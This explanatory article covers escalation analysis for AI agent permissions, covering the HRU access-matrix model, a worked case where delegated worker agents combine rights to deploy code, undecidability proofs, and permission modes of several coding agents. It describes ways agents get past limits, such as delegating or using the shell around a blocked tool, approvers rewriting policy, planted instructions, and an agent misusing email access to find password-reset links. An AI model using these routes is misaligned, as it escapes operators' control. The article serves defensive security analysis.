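# Deciding whether an AI agent's permissions can escalate to a dangerous capability

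## Agents, permissions and the escalation question

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by editing files, querying databases or running programs. The operator, who deploys the agent, sets permissions that limit these actions. Many agents can also change permissions as they work, by starting other agents, passing rights to them, or editing their own settings files. Through these changes, initial permissions that looked harmless can combine to give an agent a capability the operator never granted. Escalation analysis is the study of whether an algorithm can tell in advance if this can happen, given the initial permissions and the rules for changing them. Computer scientists asked the same question about operating systems in the 1970s.

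Suppose a company runs two agents. A lead agent may write to the company's code repository, and an operations agent may read the deploy key, a secret needed to put new code on the production server. Neither can run its own code there, since the lead agent lacks the key and the operations agent cannot change the code. But each may start worker agents for side tasks and pass its right to any worker. A single worker can therefore receive both rights, and in four steps an agent can come to run code of its own choosing on the production server. A careful reader may find those steps unaided in this example, but hardly anyone would with forty agents and two hundred rules, so the operator would want a program to search for them.

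### Tool calls, subagents and permission rules

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, the surrounding software (the runtime) gives it a list of tools. The model writes a structured request to use one, known as a tool call, and the runtime carries out or refuses the request and returns the result to the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines the term broadly to cover any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or send something, including harmless-looking reads as well as bank transfers.

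In Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, the runtime checks each tool call against permission rules. An allow rule lets the call run without a permission prompt, an ask rule requires a human to approve it first, and a deny rule blocks it. The runtime checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A deny rule on every shell command that begins with `aws` therefore also blocks a harmless listing command that a narrower allow rule would permit. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, deny rules apply even in the mode that turns off permission prompts. Because the runtime enforces the rules, instructions to the model can influence what it attempts but not what the runtime allows. One can therefore study the rules without predicting the model's behavior.

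Claude Code reads its permission rules from settings files, and each file's location determines whom its settings apply to. These files change during ordinary work. When a user answers a prompt for a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a new allow rule, which normally applies to later sessions anywhere in the same code repository. The operator doesn't always write the initial settings, either. Docker, whose agent runtime has the same kind of rules, warns that an agent's author may have set its safety mode in a configuration that the user downloaded. The user's own preference overrides the author's, but if the user hasn't set one, an author's default of "autonomous" makes a new session run every tool call without asking.

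A subagent is an agent that another agent starts. According to Anthropic, a subagent in Claude Code works on a side task in its own context and returns a summary. It inherits the main conversation's tools, except for a few that the runtime removes, and the built-in subagents also inherit the permission rules. Subagents can start further subagents, up to a depth limit. A text file defines each custom subagent's instructions and tools. Claude can write that file when a user asks, and the runtime usually detects it within seconds and uses it for the next delegation. Even if an operator has defined no subagents, the agent can start a general-purpose one that Anthropic supplies, unless the operator disables it.

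Surapani and colleagues represent delegation, the passing of authority from one party to another, as a graph of who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The graph can branch and merge. In the two-agent company, the problem arises from merging, because two lines of delegation that are harmless separately end in the same worker. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a valid permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. For example, an agent allowed to open a document is not necessarily allowed to send it. They also want evaluations to cover the unauthorised effects that remain possible, as well as those an agent actually produced. Escalation analysis examines these possible effects, which a clean record of past behaviour cannot rule out.

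### The access matrix and its commands

An algorithm needs a description of the permissions at one moment and a description of how they may change. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) supplied the first description, the access matrix. This table has a row for each subject (whoever acts) and a column for each object (whatever is acted on), and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Subjects have columns too, since one program may hold rights over another.

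Lampson added rules for changing the table. The owner of an object may enter any right to it in any row. Anyone else who holds a right may copy it to another row only if it carries a "copy flag". Without the flag, Lampson argued, nobody could stop a half-debugged subordinate program from giving access away. But these rules still let a third party give rights to a subordinate program without going through its superior, as when someone helps a program cheat on a test. Lampson therefore proposed that the giver must first hold a special right, "augment", over the receiver. The two-agent company has the same gap Lampson identified fifty-five years ago, because its operations agent can give the deploy key to the lead agent's worker. Under the proposed rule, the operations agent could do this only if it had "augment" over that worker.

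Graham and Denning soon worked the matrix up into a fuller model, with a fixed set of rules for creating and deleting subjects and objects and for granting rights. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, then left the choice of rules to whoever designs the system and prescribed only their form. They call such a rule a command. It has a name, some parameters, a list of conditions and a body. Each condition requires that a certain right be present in a certain cell. If all the conditions hold, the operations in the body run in order; if one fails, nothing changes. There are six primitive operations, whose effects Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, set out exactly:

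| Operation | Effect on the matrix | Succeeds only if |
|---|---|---|
| enter r into (s, o) | adds right r to the cell | s and o exist |
| delete r from (s, o) | removes right r from the cell | s and o exist |
| create subject s | adds an empty row and column | the name s is new |
| create object o | adds an empty column | the name o is new |
| destroy subject s | removes the row and column | s exists |
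| destroy object o | removes the column | o exists |

The body of a command contains no loops, branches or calls to other commands, and a condition can test for the presence of a right but not for its absence. Harrison and colleagues kept commands this simple to avoid giving the model general computing power. The model has that power anyway, so no algorithm can answer the escalation question for every set of commands written in this form.

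A permission system consists of a starting matrix and a finite list of commands. Harrison and colleagues left the order of the commands open because accesses and changes of privilege in real systems are unpredictable. This suits agents even better, since a model picks each step based on what it has just read. The analysis covers every sequence that the rules permit, including those that no sensible agent would try.

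Translating a runtime's rules into a matrix takes some judgement. An allowed tool call becomes a right in a cell, and a denied one is left out. An ask rule can be treated as either. If the human might approve the call, it is safer to enter the right, because leaving it out assumes that the human will refuse every time it matters. Rules in a shared settings file are harder to represent, because they apply to every later session and no command can name an unlimited number of subjects. Harrison and colleagues met the same difficulty in UNIX, where a file's owner may let everybody read it. They entered the permission once, in the cell where the file's own row and column meet, and had the command for reading check that cell.

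### The two agents as a permission system

The company's matrix starts with two subjects (Lead and Ops) and three other objects (Repo, Key and Server). Each agent holds the right `delegate` to itself, which means it may start workers and pass rights to them.

| | Lead | Ops | Repo | Key | Server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | delegate | | write | | |
| Ops | | delegate | | read | |

Four commands govern all change. The right `worker` is only a label, by which the commands can recognise a worker.

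```
command SPAWN(parent, child)
  if   delegate in (parent, parent)
  then create subject child
       enter worker into (child, child)

command PASS_WRITE(giver, receiver)
  if   delegate in (giver, giver)
  and  write in (giver, Repo)
  and  worker in (receiver, receiver)
  then enter write into (receiver, Repo)

command PASS_KEY(giver, receiver)
  if   delegate in (giver, giver)
  and  read in (giver, Key)
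  and  worker in (receiver, receiver)
  then enter read into (receiver, Key)

command DEPLOY(agent)
  if   write in (agent, Repo)
  and  read in (agent, Key)
  then enter run into (agent, Server)
```

(Strictly, Repo, Key and Server ought to be parameters like the rest, with a label unique to each so that no other object could take its place. Fixed names are easier to read.)

The right `run` to Server is what the operator has declared must never be reached, and a right or set of rights with that status is a dangerous capability. An escalation is a sequence of permitted commands that leads from the starting matrix to a dangerous capability that was absent there. A system with no escalation is safe, though the literature contains several rival definitions of that word. This system is not safe:

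| Step | Command | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SPAWN(Lead, W) | W appears, with the label `worker` |
| 2 | PASS_WRITE(Lead, W) | W may write to Repo |
| 3 | PASS_KEY(Ops, W) | W may read Key |
| 4 | DEPLOY(W) | W may run code on Server |

The shortest escalation takes four steps. DEPLOY requires a subject with both rights, and none exists at the start. Both passing commands give rights only to workers, and there are no workers yet, so an agent must first spawn one. The worker must then receive each right separately before it can run DEPLOY. Ops could spawn the worker instead, and the rights could be passed in either order, without changing the number of steps. No agent breaks a rule at any step, and the lead agent may not know that its worker has the key.

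One such sequence is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but showing that it is safe requires an argument that covers every sequence. Tripunitara and Li give a small example in which a user, alice, owns one file, and six commands create, destroy and transfer things. The only command that grants the right `read` requires the giver to have `read` already. Nobody has it at the start, so nobody can ever get it. Similar reasoning would show that the company's system is safe if the operator removed PASS_KEY. The key would then stay with Ops, which can never receive `write` because it is not a worker, so no subject could ever meet both conditions of DEPLOY.

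None of the four commands deletes or destroys anything, so the example is monotone, meaning that rights only accumulate and nothing depends on a right being absent. This makes it easier to reason about than most real runtimes, where users revoke permissions and subagents finish and disappear.

### How hard the question can be

Checking every possible matrix may never finish, because SPAWN puts no limit on the number of workers and so the matrix can keep growing. With a single worker, the company's matrix has three rows and six columns, and each of its 18 cells can hold any combination of five rights. That makes 2^90 conceivable matrices, about 10^27, though the commands can reach very few of them. An operator needs to know whether a better method exists and how its running time grows with the size of the permission system.

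A question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly for every input, and undecidable if none does. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class in which every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and coNP is the class in which every "no" answer does. PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains the other three.

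If the shortest escalation can never be very long, deciding whether one exists is in NP, because the list of commands is a proof that anyone can check by replaying it. Deciding whether the system is safe is the same question with the answers reversed, so it is in coNP. Harrison and colleagues thought that safe systems probably have no short proofs of safety in general, even within a very restricted class. If they were right, someone who finds an escalation can always convince an operator of the danger quickly, but there isn't always a quick way to convince the operator that a safe system is safe.

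The hardest problems in NP are the NP-complete ones. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three terms each. A polynomial algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, treats this link as a stronger reason to believe that P and NP differ than the long record of failed attempts. Nobody has proved that they differ. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the same blog, Fortnow still counts P versus NP among the problems that AI has not solved.

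Older papers often go further and say that NP-complete questions need exponential time. Harrison and colleagues wrote in 1976 that one of their permission problems was "almost certainly" of that kind. Later researchers could cite a precise conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. The new algorithm, which Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), handles n variables in time of about 2 raised to a multiple of n·log log n/√(log n), an exponent that grows a little more slowly than n. This is still far from polynomial, and it does not extend to all of NP, because translating a problem into 3-SAT can add enough variables to cancel the gain. Some permission questions may well need exponential time, but the conjecture no longer supports that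 claim. Calling one of them hard means that nobody knows a polynomial algorithm for it, and that finding one would give polynomial algorithms for all of NP.

This kind of hardness concerns the worst case, so a hard question may still be answerable in practice for a particular permission system. Programs that solve large logical formulas in practice mostly use conflict-driven clause learning, and Fortnow expects the new algorithm will never beat it. Undecidability, by contrast, doesn't depend on any conjecture about P and NP, and no faster algorithm or machine will remove it.

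## What counts as escalation

Harrison and colleagues described the safety question informally as whether some sequence of commands can enter a right in a cell "where it did not exist before". "Before" could mean just before the right goes in, which is how their formal definition reads, or it could mean at the start. Tripunitara and Li noticed that the two readings can give opposite answers for the same system. They call them leak-safety and simple-safety:

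- A system is leak-unsafe for a right r if the commands can lead to a matrix in which some command performs an operation that enters r into a cell that lacked r immediately before that operation.
- A system is simple-unsafe for r if the commands can lead to a matrix in which some cell contains r, and that cell either did not exist at the start or did not contain r then.

One can ask either question about a right anywhere in the matrix, about a right to one object, or about one subject's right to one object. Tripunitara and Li write these versions as (r), (o,r) and (s,o,r), which makes six notions of safety in all. In the two-agent company, where the dangerous capability is `run` on Server, the simple-safety questions have these answers:

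| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (r) | Can `run` appear in any new cell? | yes |
| (o,r) | Can anyone new get `run` on Server? | yes |
| (s,o,r) | Can Lead get `run` on Server? | no |
| (s,o,r) | Can Ops get `run` on Server? | no |
| (s,o,r) | Can a subject that does not exist yet get `run` on Server? | yes |

An operator who asked only about the two agents in the starting matrix would get correct answers but miss the escalation. Asking about one new subject as well is enough to catch it, because unused names are interchangeable and any new subject could obtain whatever another could. Tripunitara and Li therefore answer the (o,r) question by asking the (s,o,r) question once for each existing subject and once for an unused name.

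### Rights that come and go

Suppose the operator removes PASS_KEY and adds two commands that let the operations agent give up its access to the deploy key after each release and take it back before the next. Each time the agent takes it back, `read` enters a cell that lacked it just before. The system is therefore leak-unsafe for `read`, but it is simple-safe because the agent never holds a right that it lacked at the start.

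Simple-safety gives the sensible answer here, but it would give the same answer if the operator had revoked the key because the agent was misbehaving. In that case, the operator should repeat the analysis with the matrix after the revocation as the initial state. The agent then starts without the right, so regaining it counts as escalation.

A right can also appear and vanish within a single command. Harrison and colleagues gave the example of an indirect read, where one subject reads a file through another subject that has access to it. Their command enters `read` into the first subject's cell and immediately deletes it, so the matrix is the same before and after. They still counted this as a leak, because a real procedure would have code between the two operations that passes on the file's contents. It does not count under simple-safety, because the right is gone when the command ends.

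Tripunitara and Li object that the older definition lets subjects use a right granted by a command before the command finishes. If a later operation in that command failed, the system would have to undo the grant, but the subject might already have used the right. They knew of no access control system that worked this way. Simple-safety treats each command as atomic, meaning it takes effect completely or not at all.

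With agents, however, the older worry is realistic. A user may approve a shell command for one call only, but that call can run for minutes and start other programs. An analyst should model the approval as two commands, one that enters the right and one that deletes it. The right is then present in the matrix between the two commands, so simple-safety covers it. With that precaution, simple-safety suits agents better than leak-safety, because almost any runtime in which permissions expire and return would count as unsafe under leak-safety.

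### An error in the original proof

The two definitions also matter for a proof that several textbooks copied before Tripunitara and Li found a mistake in it. Harrison and colleagues studied systems in which every command contains a single primitive operation. (The company's system is not one of them, because SPAWN both creates a worker and labels it.) They argued that deciding whether such a system is unsafe is in NP, because the shortest leaking sequence is never very long.

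They first argued that leaving out every delete and destroy command cannot stop a later command from working, because commands test only for the presence of rights. They then replaced all the new objects with a single new subject, which is possible because no command can both create an object and give it a right. The remaining sequence has at most one creation, followed by commands that each add a right where it was missing. With R rights, S subjects and O objects at the start, the sequence has at most R(S + 1)(O + 1) + 1 commands.

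Tripunitara and Li refuted the first step with a tiny system. It has one subject, which holds a right r to itself, and two commands, one that enters r and one that deletes it. The shortest leak deletes r and then enters it again, because entering r is not a leak while the cell already contains it.

Their corrected proof keeps the few deletions that can matter, which are those that clear the cell r will leak into. In the worst of its five cases, the shortest leak has at most R(S + 1)(O + 2) + R(2S + O + 2) + 4 commands. This bound is still polynomial, so the question is in NP. The original proof was already correct for simple-safety, because regaining an old right does not count as a leak there.

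Tripunitara and Li also found five flaws in a shortcut that an operator might well try. To test whether r can reach a particular object, Harrison and colleagues gave the object a unique label and added a command that enters an alarm right whenever somebody holds r to the labelled object. But the alarm goes off at once if somebody already holds r legitimately, and an object that does not exist yet cannot be labelled. Their example of a missing object is a configuration file that a program creates when it finds none. An agent's settings file can be created in the same way.

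### Three problems with one name

People use "escalation" for at least three problems, which need different fixes. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply it to any action beyond the minimum that a user's request requires. In one of their test cases, a smart-home agent serves both an owner and guests. If a guest talks the agent into opening the front door, the agent has escalated by their definition, even though it already had the right to open the door and no cell of the matrix changes. The agent had too much authority from the start, and the operator can fix this by narrowing the starting permissions, for instance with a separate agent for guests. Permission rules alone cannot reveal this kind of escalation, because it depends on which actions each request needs, and Ji and colleagues concede that this is often unknown in advance.

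An agent can have excess authority and also escalate through permitted commands. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and worked out which of them three coding agents could bring about in various configurations. OpenCode, one of these agents, has a Plan mode that blocks its file-editing tool. The agent can still edit files through the shell, which is excess authority because it has that access from the start. It can also delegate to a subagent that has the editing tool, which is escalation through permitted commands. In Plan mode, the agent could bring about the same 537 outcomes as in the ordinary Build mode. If an operator removed only the planning agent's shell, the agent could still get files edited by delegating.

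In operating systems, "privilege escalation" usually means that the software fails to enforce its permission rules. Ji and colleagues give the example of a Linux user who exploits a kernel bug to reach another user's files or gain administrator powers. No command in the permission system allows this. The rules are sound, so the repair is to fix the software. An analyst who examines the rules and assumes the software enforces them cannot find such bugs.

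*Bounded Agents* (2026) lists, among the failures of multi-agent systems, a subagent that tries to use more authority than its parent passed to it. This is escalation if the rules let the subagent obtain the extra authority, in which case a search of the rules can find it. If the rules forbid it and the attempt still succeeds, the runtime has a bug. A better-behaved model would make both failures less likely, but not impossible.

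### What an agent could do and what it would do

Escalation analysis covers what an agent could do with its permissions, however unlikely the agent is to do it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, separate an agent's competence (what it can infer or plan), its affordances (the actions its tools let it express) and its authority (the effects the surrounding system permits). Only authority belongs in the access matrix. Switching to a smarter model without changing the rules therefore doesn't change the verdict, although the new model may be much more likely to find an existing escalation.

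It would be more useful to know what the agent will actually do, but no algorithm can work this out for every agent. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, prove this from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm answers that question for all programs. Suppose a fixed permission set forbids the action DELETE_ROOT, and call an agent compliant if it never attempts a forbidden action, whatever input it receives. The proof goes as follows:

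1. Assume that there is a verifier V that can examine any agent and correctly report whether it is compliant.
2. Take any program M and any input w. Write an agent with instructions to ignore all outside instructions, simulate M on w, and attempt DELETE_ROOT if and only if M halts.
3. Run V on this agent. If V reports that the agent is not compliant, the agent must at some point attempt DELETE_ROOT, so M halts on w. If V reports that it is compliant, M never halts on w.
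4. V would therefore solve the halting problem for every M and w. Since that is impossible, V cannot exist.

The proof requires an agent that can faithfully carry out any computation and has unlimited memory. Shi and colleagues cite work that attributes this ability to agents with external memory and recursive tool use. A real machine has finite memory, which makes the question decidable in principle, but it has far too many possible states to check. The theorem also does not rule out a verifier that is right about particular agents, such as an agent with no tools.

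A runtime that blocks DELETE_ROOT will block it whether or not M halts. Shi and colleagues' theorem concerns only what an agent attempts, so their conclusion that static access control cannot govern agents does not follow. They extend the argument to runtimes that evaluate each action in context, since a harmless command that lists files may prepare for a later one that deletes everything. But a runtime that checks the deletion when it is attempted does not have to predict it. Their argument is stronger when no step gives the runtime grounds for refusal. For example, an agent with excess authority might use its permission to read email for summaries to look for password-reset links instead.

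Permission analysis avoids the theorem by making the worst-case assumption that any subject may use any permitted command at any time. For the agent in the proof, the system is then unsafe exactly when some permitted sequence of commands leads to the right to run DELETE_ROOT, whether or not M halts. The answer depends only on the starting matrix and the commands. The question is also undecidable for arbitrary commands, but an operator can choose simpler ones.

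The same assumption covers manipulation. Instructions hidden in a web page can change which commands an agent tries, but the analysis already includes every permitted sequence those instructions could cause.

### False alarms

Assuming the worst causes false alarms, because an "unsafe" verdict means only that an escalation is possible. A "safe" verdict holds for every model. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro describe this kind of analysis as giving either a reliable "no" or a "maybe".

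They also argue that assuming all programs are hostile misled researchers for decades, because it leaves out the programs that enforce restrictions. Researchers relying on this assumption had "proved" that systems built on capability tokens (unforgeable references that carry the right to use what they refer to) could not support revocation, although programmers had already built revocation into such systems.

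Spiessens and Van Roy's *A Practical Formal Model for Safety Analysis in Capability-Based Systems* analyzes an example called the Caretaker. Alice wants to let Bob use Carol for a limited time, so she gives him access to a small program that forwards his requests to Carol, and later tells the program to stop. In the older model that the paper starts from, an active program may pass on any access it holds. Under that model, Bob can obtain permanent access to Carol if he can give the program access to himself, even though the real program contains no instruction to pass on its access to Carol.

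They describe how the subjects they know behave and assume the worst only about the others. The first version of their model describes each subject with eight yes-or-no properties, such as whether it ever starts sending data to another subject, which gives 256 kinds of behaviour. Including known behaviour removes some false alarms and keeps "safe" verdicts reliable.

The company could use the same method if it replaced the operations agent with a short script that deploys reviewed code. The operator could read the script, confirm that it never gives out the key, and drop PASS_KEY from the analysis. Nobody can read a language model's weights this way, so the worst-case assumption still has to apply to an agent.

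Ordinary code can be hard to model as well. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) considers a policy layer that also alters data on its way to the agent. An analysis that treats this alteration as a black box can flag possible exposures, but some will be false alarms. It also cannot distinguish between two policies that admit the same requests but hide different fields.

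Even a "no" is reliable only if the list of commands is complete. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is direct access, from authority, which includes effects obtained through others. Bob may lack permission to read a file but still learn its contents if Alice, who can read it, sends him copies. Similarly, removing PASS_KEY keeps `read` from spreading through the company's matrix, but an operations agent that can send messages could paste the key into one. The analyst therefore has to include such messages as commands.

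### Which subjects to trust

Some subjects can cause an escalation at will. Harrison and colleagues pointed out that a file's owner can always grant access to it, so a test that includes the owner trivially returns "unsafe". They advised deleting the owner from the matrix before the test, along with any other "reliable" subjects whom the owner trusts not to pass the right on. Li and Tripunitara, in *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control*, similarly define trusted users as those who have the authority to bring about a state that violates the security requirements, but whom the organisation trusts not to do so.

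This choice can decide the verdict. If the company's operator treats the operations agent as reliable and deletes it from the analysis, nothing is left that could pass on the key, and the system counts as safe. But the operations agent is a language model, and it may well read support tickets that outsiders wrote. A long record of good work does not make it reliable in the required sense. As Zhang and Zhang argue, such a record is evidence of competence but does not establish that the agent resists planted instructions or that its subagents deserve the same trust. The agent may also have produced much of that evidence itself.

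It is harder to decide how far to trust the human who answers permission prompts, and much can depend on that decision. Chen and colleagues report that 597 of the 599 outcomes are possible in the Ask mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent can bring about 318 of them alone and needs the user's approval for the other 279. An analysis would therefore find 318 reachable outcomes if it assumed the user always refuses, and 597 if it assumed the user might approve anything. In Full Access mode, the agent can bring about all 599 alone.

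Codex also has an Auto mode, in which a second language model reviews requests instead of the user. Its counts are the same as in Ask mode, but they measure only how many parties must take part, not how well the reviewer judges. The reviewing model may be vulnerable to the same planted instructions as the agent, so an operator who relies on the counts alone may trust it too much. Subagents don't add the protection of a second party, because in Codex a child agent has the same authority as its parent, and starting one requires no one else's consent.

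The operator can run the analysis twice, once with an approver who refuses everything and once with one who approves everything. Escalations found in the first run need no human mistake, so the operator should fix them first. Those that appear only in the second run show which approvals the system's safety depends on. How reliable those approvals are depends partly on how often the runtime asks for them. In the default mode of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, 473 of the 552 possible outcomes need the user's confirmation, and a person who has to confirm nearly everything may stop reading the prompts.

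Approvers can sometimes change an agent's permissions as well as approve its actions. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) demonstrates an attack on a widely deployed coding agent in which a party trusted only to answer permission prompts rewrites the operator's policy by attaching rule updates to its answers. An analyst who had deleted the approver from the matrix as reliable would miss this escalation. The approver should therefore stay in the matrix, with a command for every change an answer can make, unless the operator would trust the same person to edit the rules directly.

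## Why no algorithm answers the question for every permission system

An operator who has listed every command and decided which subjects to trust may still be unable to find out whether the system is safe. Harrison and colleagues proved in 1976 that no algorithm can answer this question correctly for every starting matrix and list of commands. They showed how to turn any computer program into a permission system that has an escalation exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether a system is safe would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing had proved impossible.

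### Turning a machine into permissions

The proof starts from a Turing machine, the simple computer that Turing invented for his own argument. Its tape is a row of cells that starts at cell 1 and extends to the right without end. Each cell holds one symbol, initially a blank. The machine is always in one of finitely many states, and its head is on one cell at a time. For one combination of the current state and the symbol under the head, each instruction specifies the symbol to write over the old one, whether to move the head one cell left or right (never left from cell 1), and the state to enter next. The machine halts when it reaches a special final state. Although it is slow, a Turing machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

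Harrison and colleagues represent the machine in an access matrix as follows:

| Turing machine | Access matrix |
|---|---|
| A cell of the tape | A subject |
| Cell 2 lies just to the right of cell 1 | Subject 1 holds `own` to subject 2 |
| A cell contains a certain symbol | The subject holds a right with that symbol's name to itself |
| The head is on a cell, and the machine is in a certain state | The subject holds a right with that state's name to itself |
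| A cell is the last one the head has reached so far | The subject holds `end` to itself |

A subject's rights to itself are on the diagonal of the matrix, so the diagonal stores the contents of the tape. Only tape cells that the head has already visited need subjects, so the matrix is always finite.

An instruction that moves the head left becomes one command, while one that moves it right becomes two, because the next cell may not have a subject yet. One of the two commands gives the new state to an existing subject, and the other creates the subject first.

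### A machine that takes two steps

Consider a machine with two instructions:

- In state `start` on a blank cell, write `mark`, move right and enter state `back`.
- In state `back` on a blank cell, write `mark`, move left and enter state `final`.

A single agent, A1, stands for the first cell.

| | A1 |
|---|---|
| A1 | start, blank, end |

The first instruction moves the head right, and A1 is the last cell, so the command that applies is the one that starts a subagent:

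```
command GROW(s, t)
  if   end in (s, s)
  and  start in (s, s)
  and  blank in (s, s)
  then delete start from (s, s)
       delete blank from (s, s)
       enter mark into (s, s)
       create subject t
       enter own into (s, t)
       enter blank into (t, t)
       enter back into (t, t)
       delete end from (s, s)
       enter end into (t, t)
```

After GROW(A1, A2), the first cell contains a mark and the head is on the second:

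| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | mark | own |
| A2 | | back, blank, end |

The second instruction moves the head left:

```
command LEFT(s, t)
  if   own in (s, t)
  and  back in (t, t)
  and  blank in (t, t)
  then delete back from (t, t)
       delete blank from (t, t)
       enter mark into (t, t)
       enter final into (s, s)
```

After LEFT(A1, A2), the machine has halted:

| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
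| A1 | mark, final | own |
| A2 | | mark, end |

If the operator has declared that `final` must never be reached, these two commands are an escalation. The first instruction also needs a third command for the case where the cell to the right already has a subject, which never happens in this run. The agents need no intelligence, because the computation takes place entirely in the changing pattern of rights.

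### Why escalation and halting coincide

The encoding would fail if some sequence of commands could produce `final` even though the machine never halts. Harrison and colleagues rule this out by showing that at most one command applies at any moment. The starting matrix contains exactly one state, and every command deletes one state and enters one. Each subject also has exactly one symbol, so the state and the symbol beside it determine a single instruction. If that instruction moves the head right, `end` determines which of its two commands applies, because the last subject never owns another. Even hostile agents can therefore only advance the machine's computation or stop.

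Suppose an algorithm could decide safety for every permission system. Given any Turing machine, a program could write out the matching matrix and commands, then run the algorithm to check whether `final` can appear. The algorithm would return "unsafe" if the machine halts and "safe" if it never does, which would solve the halting problem. Since no algorithm can solve the halting problem, no algorithm can decide safety for every permission system.

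Tripunitara and Li found a small gap in the proof. If a machine's first state is also its final state, it halts without taking a step, so no command ever enters `final` and the system counts as safe. Checking for this case before building the matrix closes the gap. They also point out that the proof works for simple-safety, and that the narrower questions about one object or one subject are undecidable too, because answering them would answer the general question.

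For some fixed lists of commands, no algorithm can decide safety for every starting matrix. Harrison and colleagues proved this with a universal Turing machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and imitates it. The universal machine's own instructions never change, so they yield one fixed list of commands, and only the starting matrix varies. If a vendor sells a runtime whose fixed commands can imitate a universal machine, and each customer chooses the starting permissions, the vendor cannot supply a checker that is right for every customer.

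### What the proof needs from the rules

The encoding needs an unlimited supply of new subjects, because a machine may need an unlimited amount of tape. It also needs commands that test several cells of the matrix at once. LEFT checks the subagent's own cell for the state and the symbol, and the parent's row for `own`. Without the test for `own`, anyone could run LEFT with an unrelated subject in the parent's place. The head would then jump across the tape, and `final` might appear even though the real machine never halts.

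GROW also has to create a subagent and label it in a single command, so the encoding does not work in systems that allow only one operation per command.

The two-agent company's rules have all these features, since SPAWN can create and label any number of workers and PASS_KEY tests three different cells. The company's system is still easy to analyze, but an operator cannot dismiss the theorem just because agent runtimes have simpler rules than the 1976 model.

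Questions about agent policies can also be undecidable, even if the policies create no subjects. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) considers policies that keep two counters, each of which can go up, go down and be tested for zero. A policy might use one to track outstanding approvals. Two such counters can simulate any Turing machine because they can grow without limit and so take the place of its tape. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every such policy, even whether it ever forbids anything. The paper also describes a decidable class of policies whose counters only go up. These policies can still express a spending cap or a ban on sending after a revocation.

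### Undecidable even without deletion

GROW and LEFT both delete rights, since the state has to leave one cell when it enters another. But Harrison and Ruzzo proved in *Monotonic Protection Systems* (1978) that the question stays undecidable for monotone systems, where rights only accumulate, even if no command has more than two conditions. It is decidable for monotone systems with one condition per command, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University.

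An encoding without deletion has to leave old rights in place and keep them harmless. This is fairly easy when encoding a puzzle that the logician Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. The puzzle has a few kinds of tile, each with one word on its top half and another on its bottom half, and each kind can be used as often as necessary. A solution is a row of tiles whose top halves spell the same text as the bottom halves. For example, if tile 1 has "a" above "ab" and tile 2 has "ba" above "a", then tile 1 followed by tile 2 spells "aba" on both halves. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm can tell for every set of tiles whether a solution exists.

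To turn the puzzle into permissions, start with two subjects, T for the top text and B for the bottom text, and give T the rights `open` and `same` to B. Each letter laid down later becomes a new subject, and a right named after the letter links it to the subject before it. These commands lay tile 1, compare the letter "a" in the two texts, and raise an alarm if the texts match:

```
command PLACE_1(x, y, t1, b1, b2)
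  if   open in (x, y)
  then create subject t1
       create subject b1
       create subject b2
       enter a into (x, t1)
       enter a into (y, b1)
       enter b into (b1, b2)
       enter open into (t1, b2)
       enter placed into (t1, b2)

command TOP_a(x, y, t)
  if   same in (x, y)
  and  a in (x, t)
  then enter half_a into (t, y)

command BOTTOM_a(t, y, b)
  if   half_a in (t, y)
  and  a in (y, b)
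  then enter same into (t, b)

command MATCH(x, y)
  if   placed in (x, y)
  and  same in (x, y)
  then enter alarm into (x, y)
```

Tile 2 needs its own PLACE command, and the letter "b" needs its own TOP and BOTTOM, making seven commands in all. The `placed` right connects the last letters of the top and bottom texts after the same tiles. The `same` right connects two letters if the texts leading up to them are identical. So `alarm` can appear exactly when the puzzle has a solution. No command deletes anything or has more than two conditions.

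PLACE_1 does not remove the old `open` right, so someone can use it again to lay a different tile at the same point. This creates a second branch, with its own subjects, that represents another legitimate attempt at the puzzle. Letters from different branches may match, but no `placed` right connects them, so they cannot set off the alarm. The Turing machine encoding could not leave old rights in place like this, because a state left in an old cell would act as a second head.

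### Searching for an escalation

An operator can always run a program that searches for an escalation. From any matrix, the program tries every command with every choice of existing subjects and objects and a few unused names. This gives a finite list of next matrices, and the program repeats the process for each. If the shortest escalation has n commands, the program finds it in round n. *Decidability* (2014), a set of slides from a computer security course, calls the unsafe systems "recursively enumerable", meaning that a program can list all of them if it runs forever.

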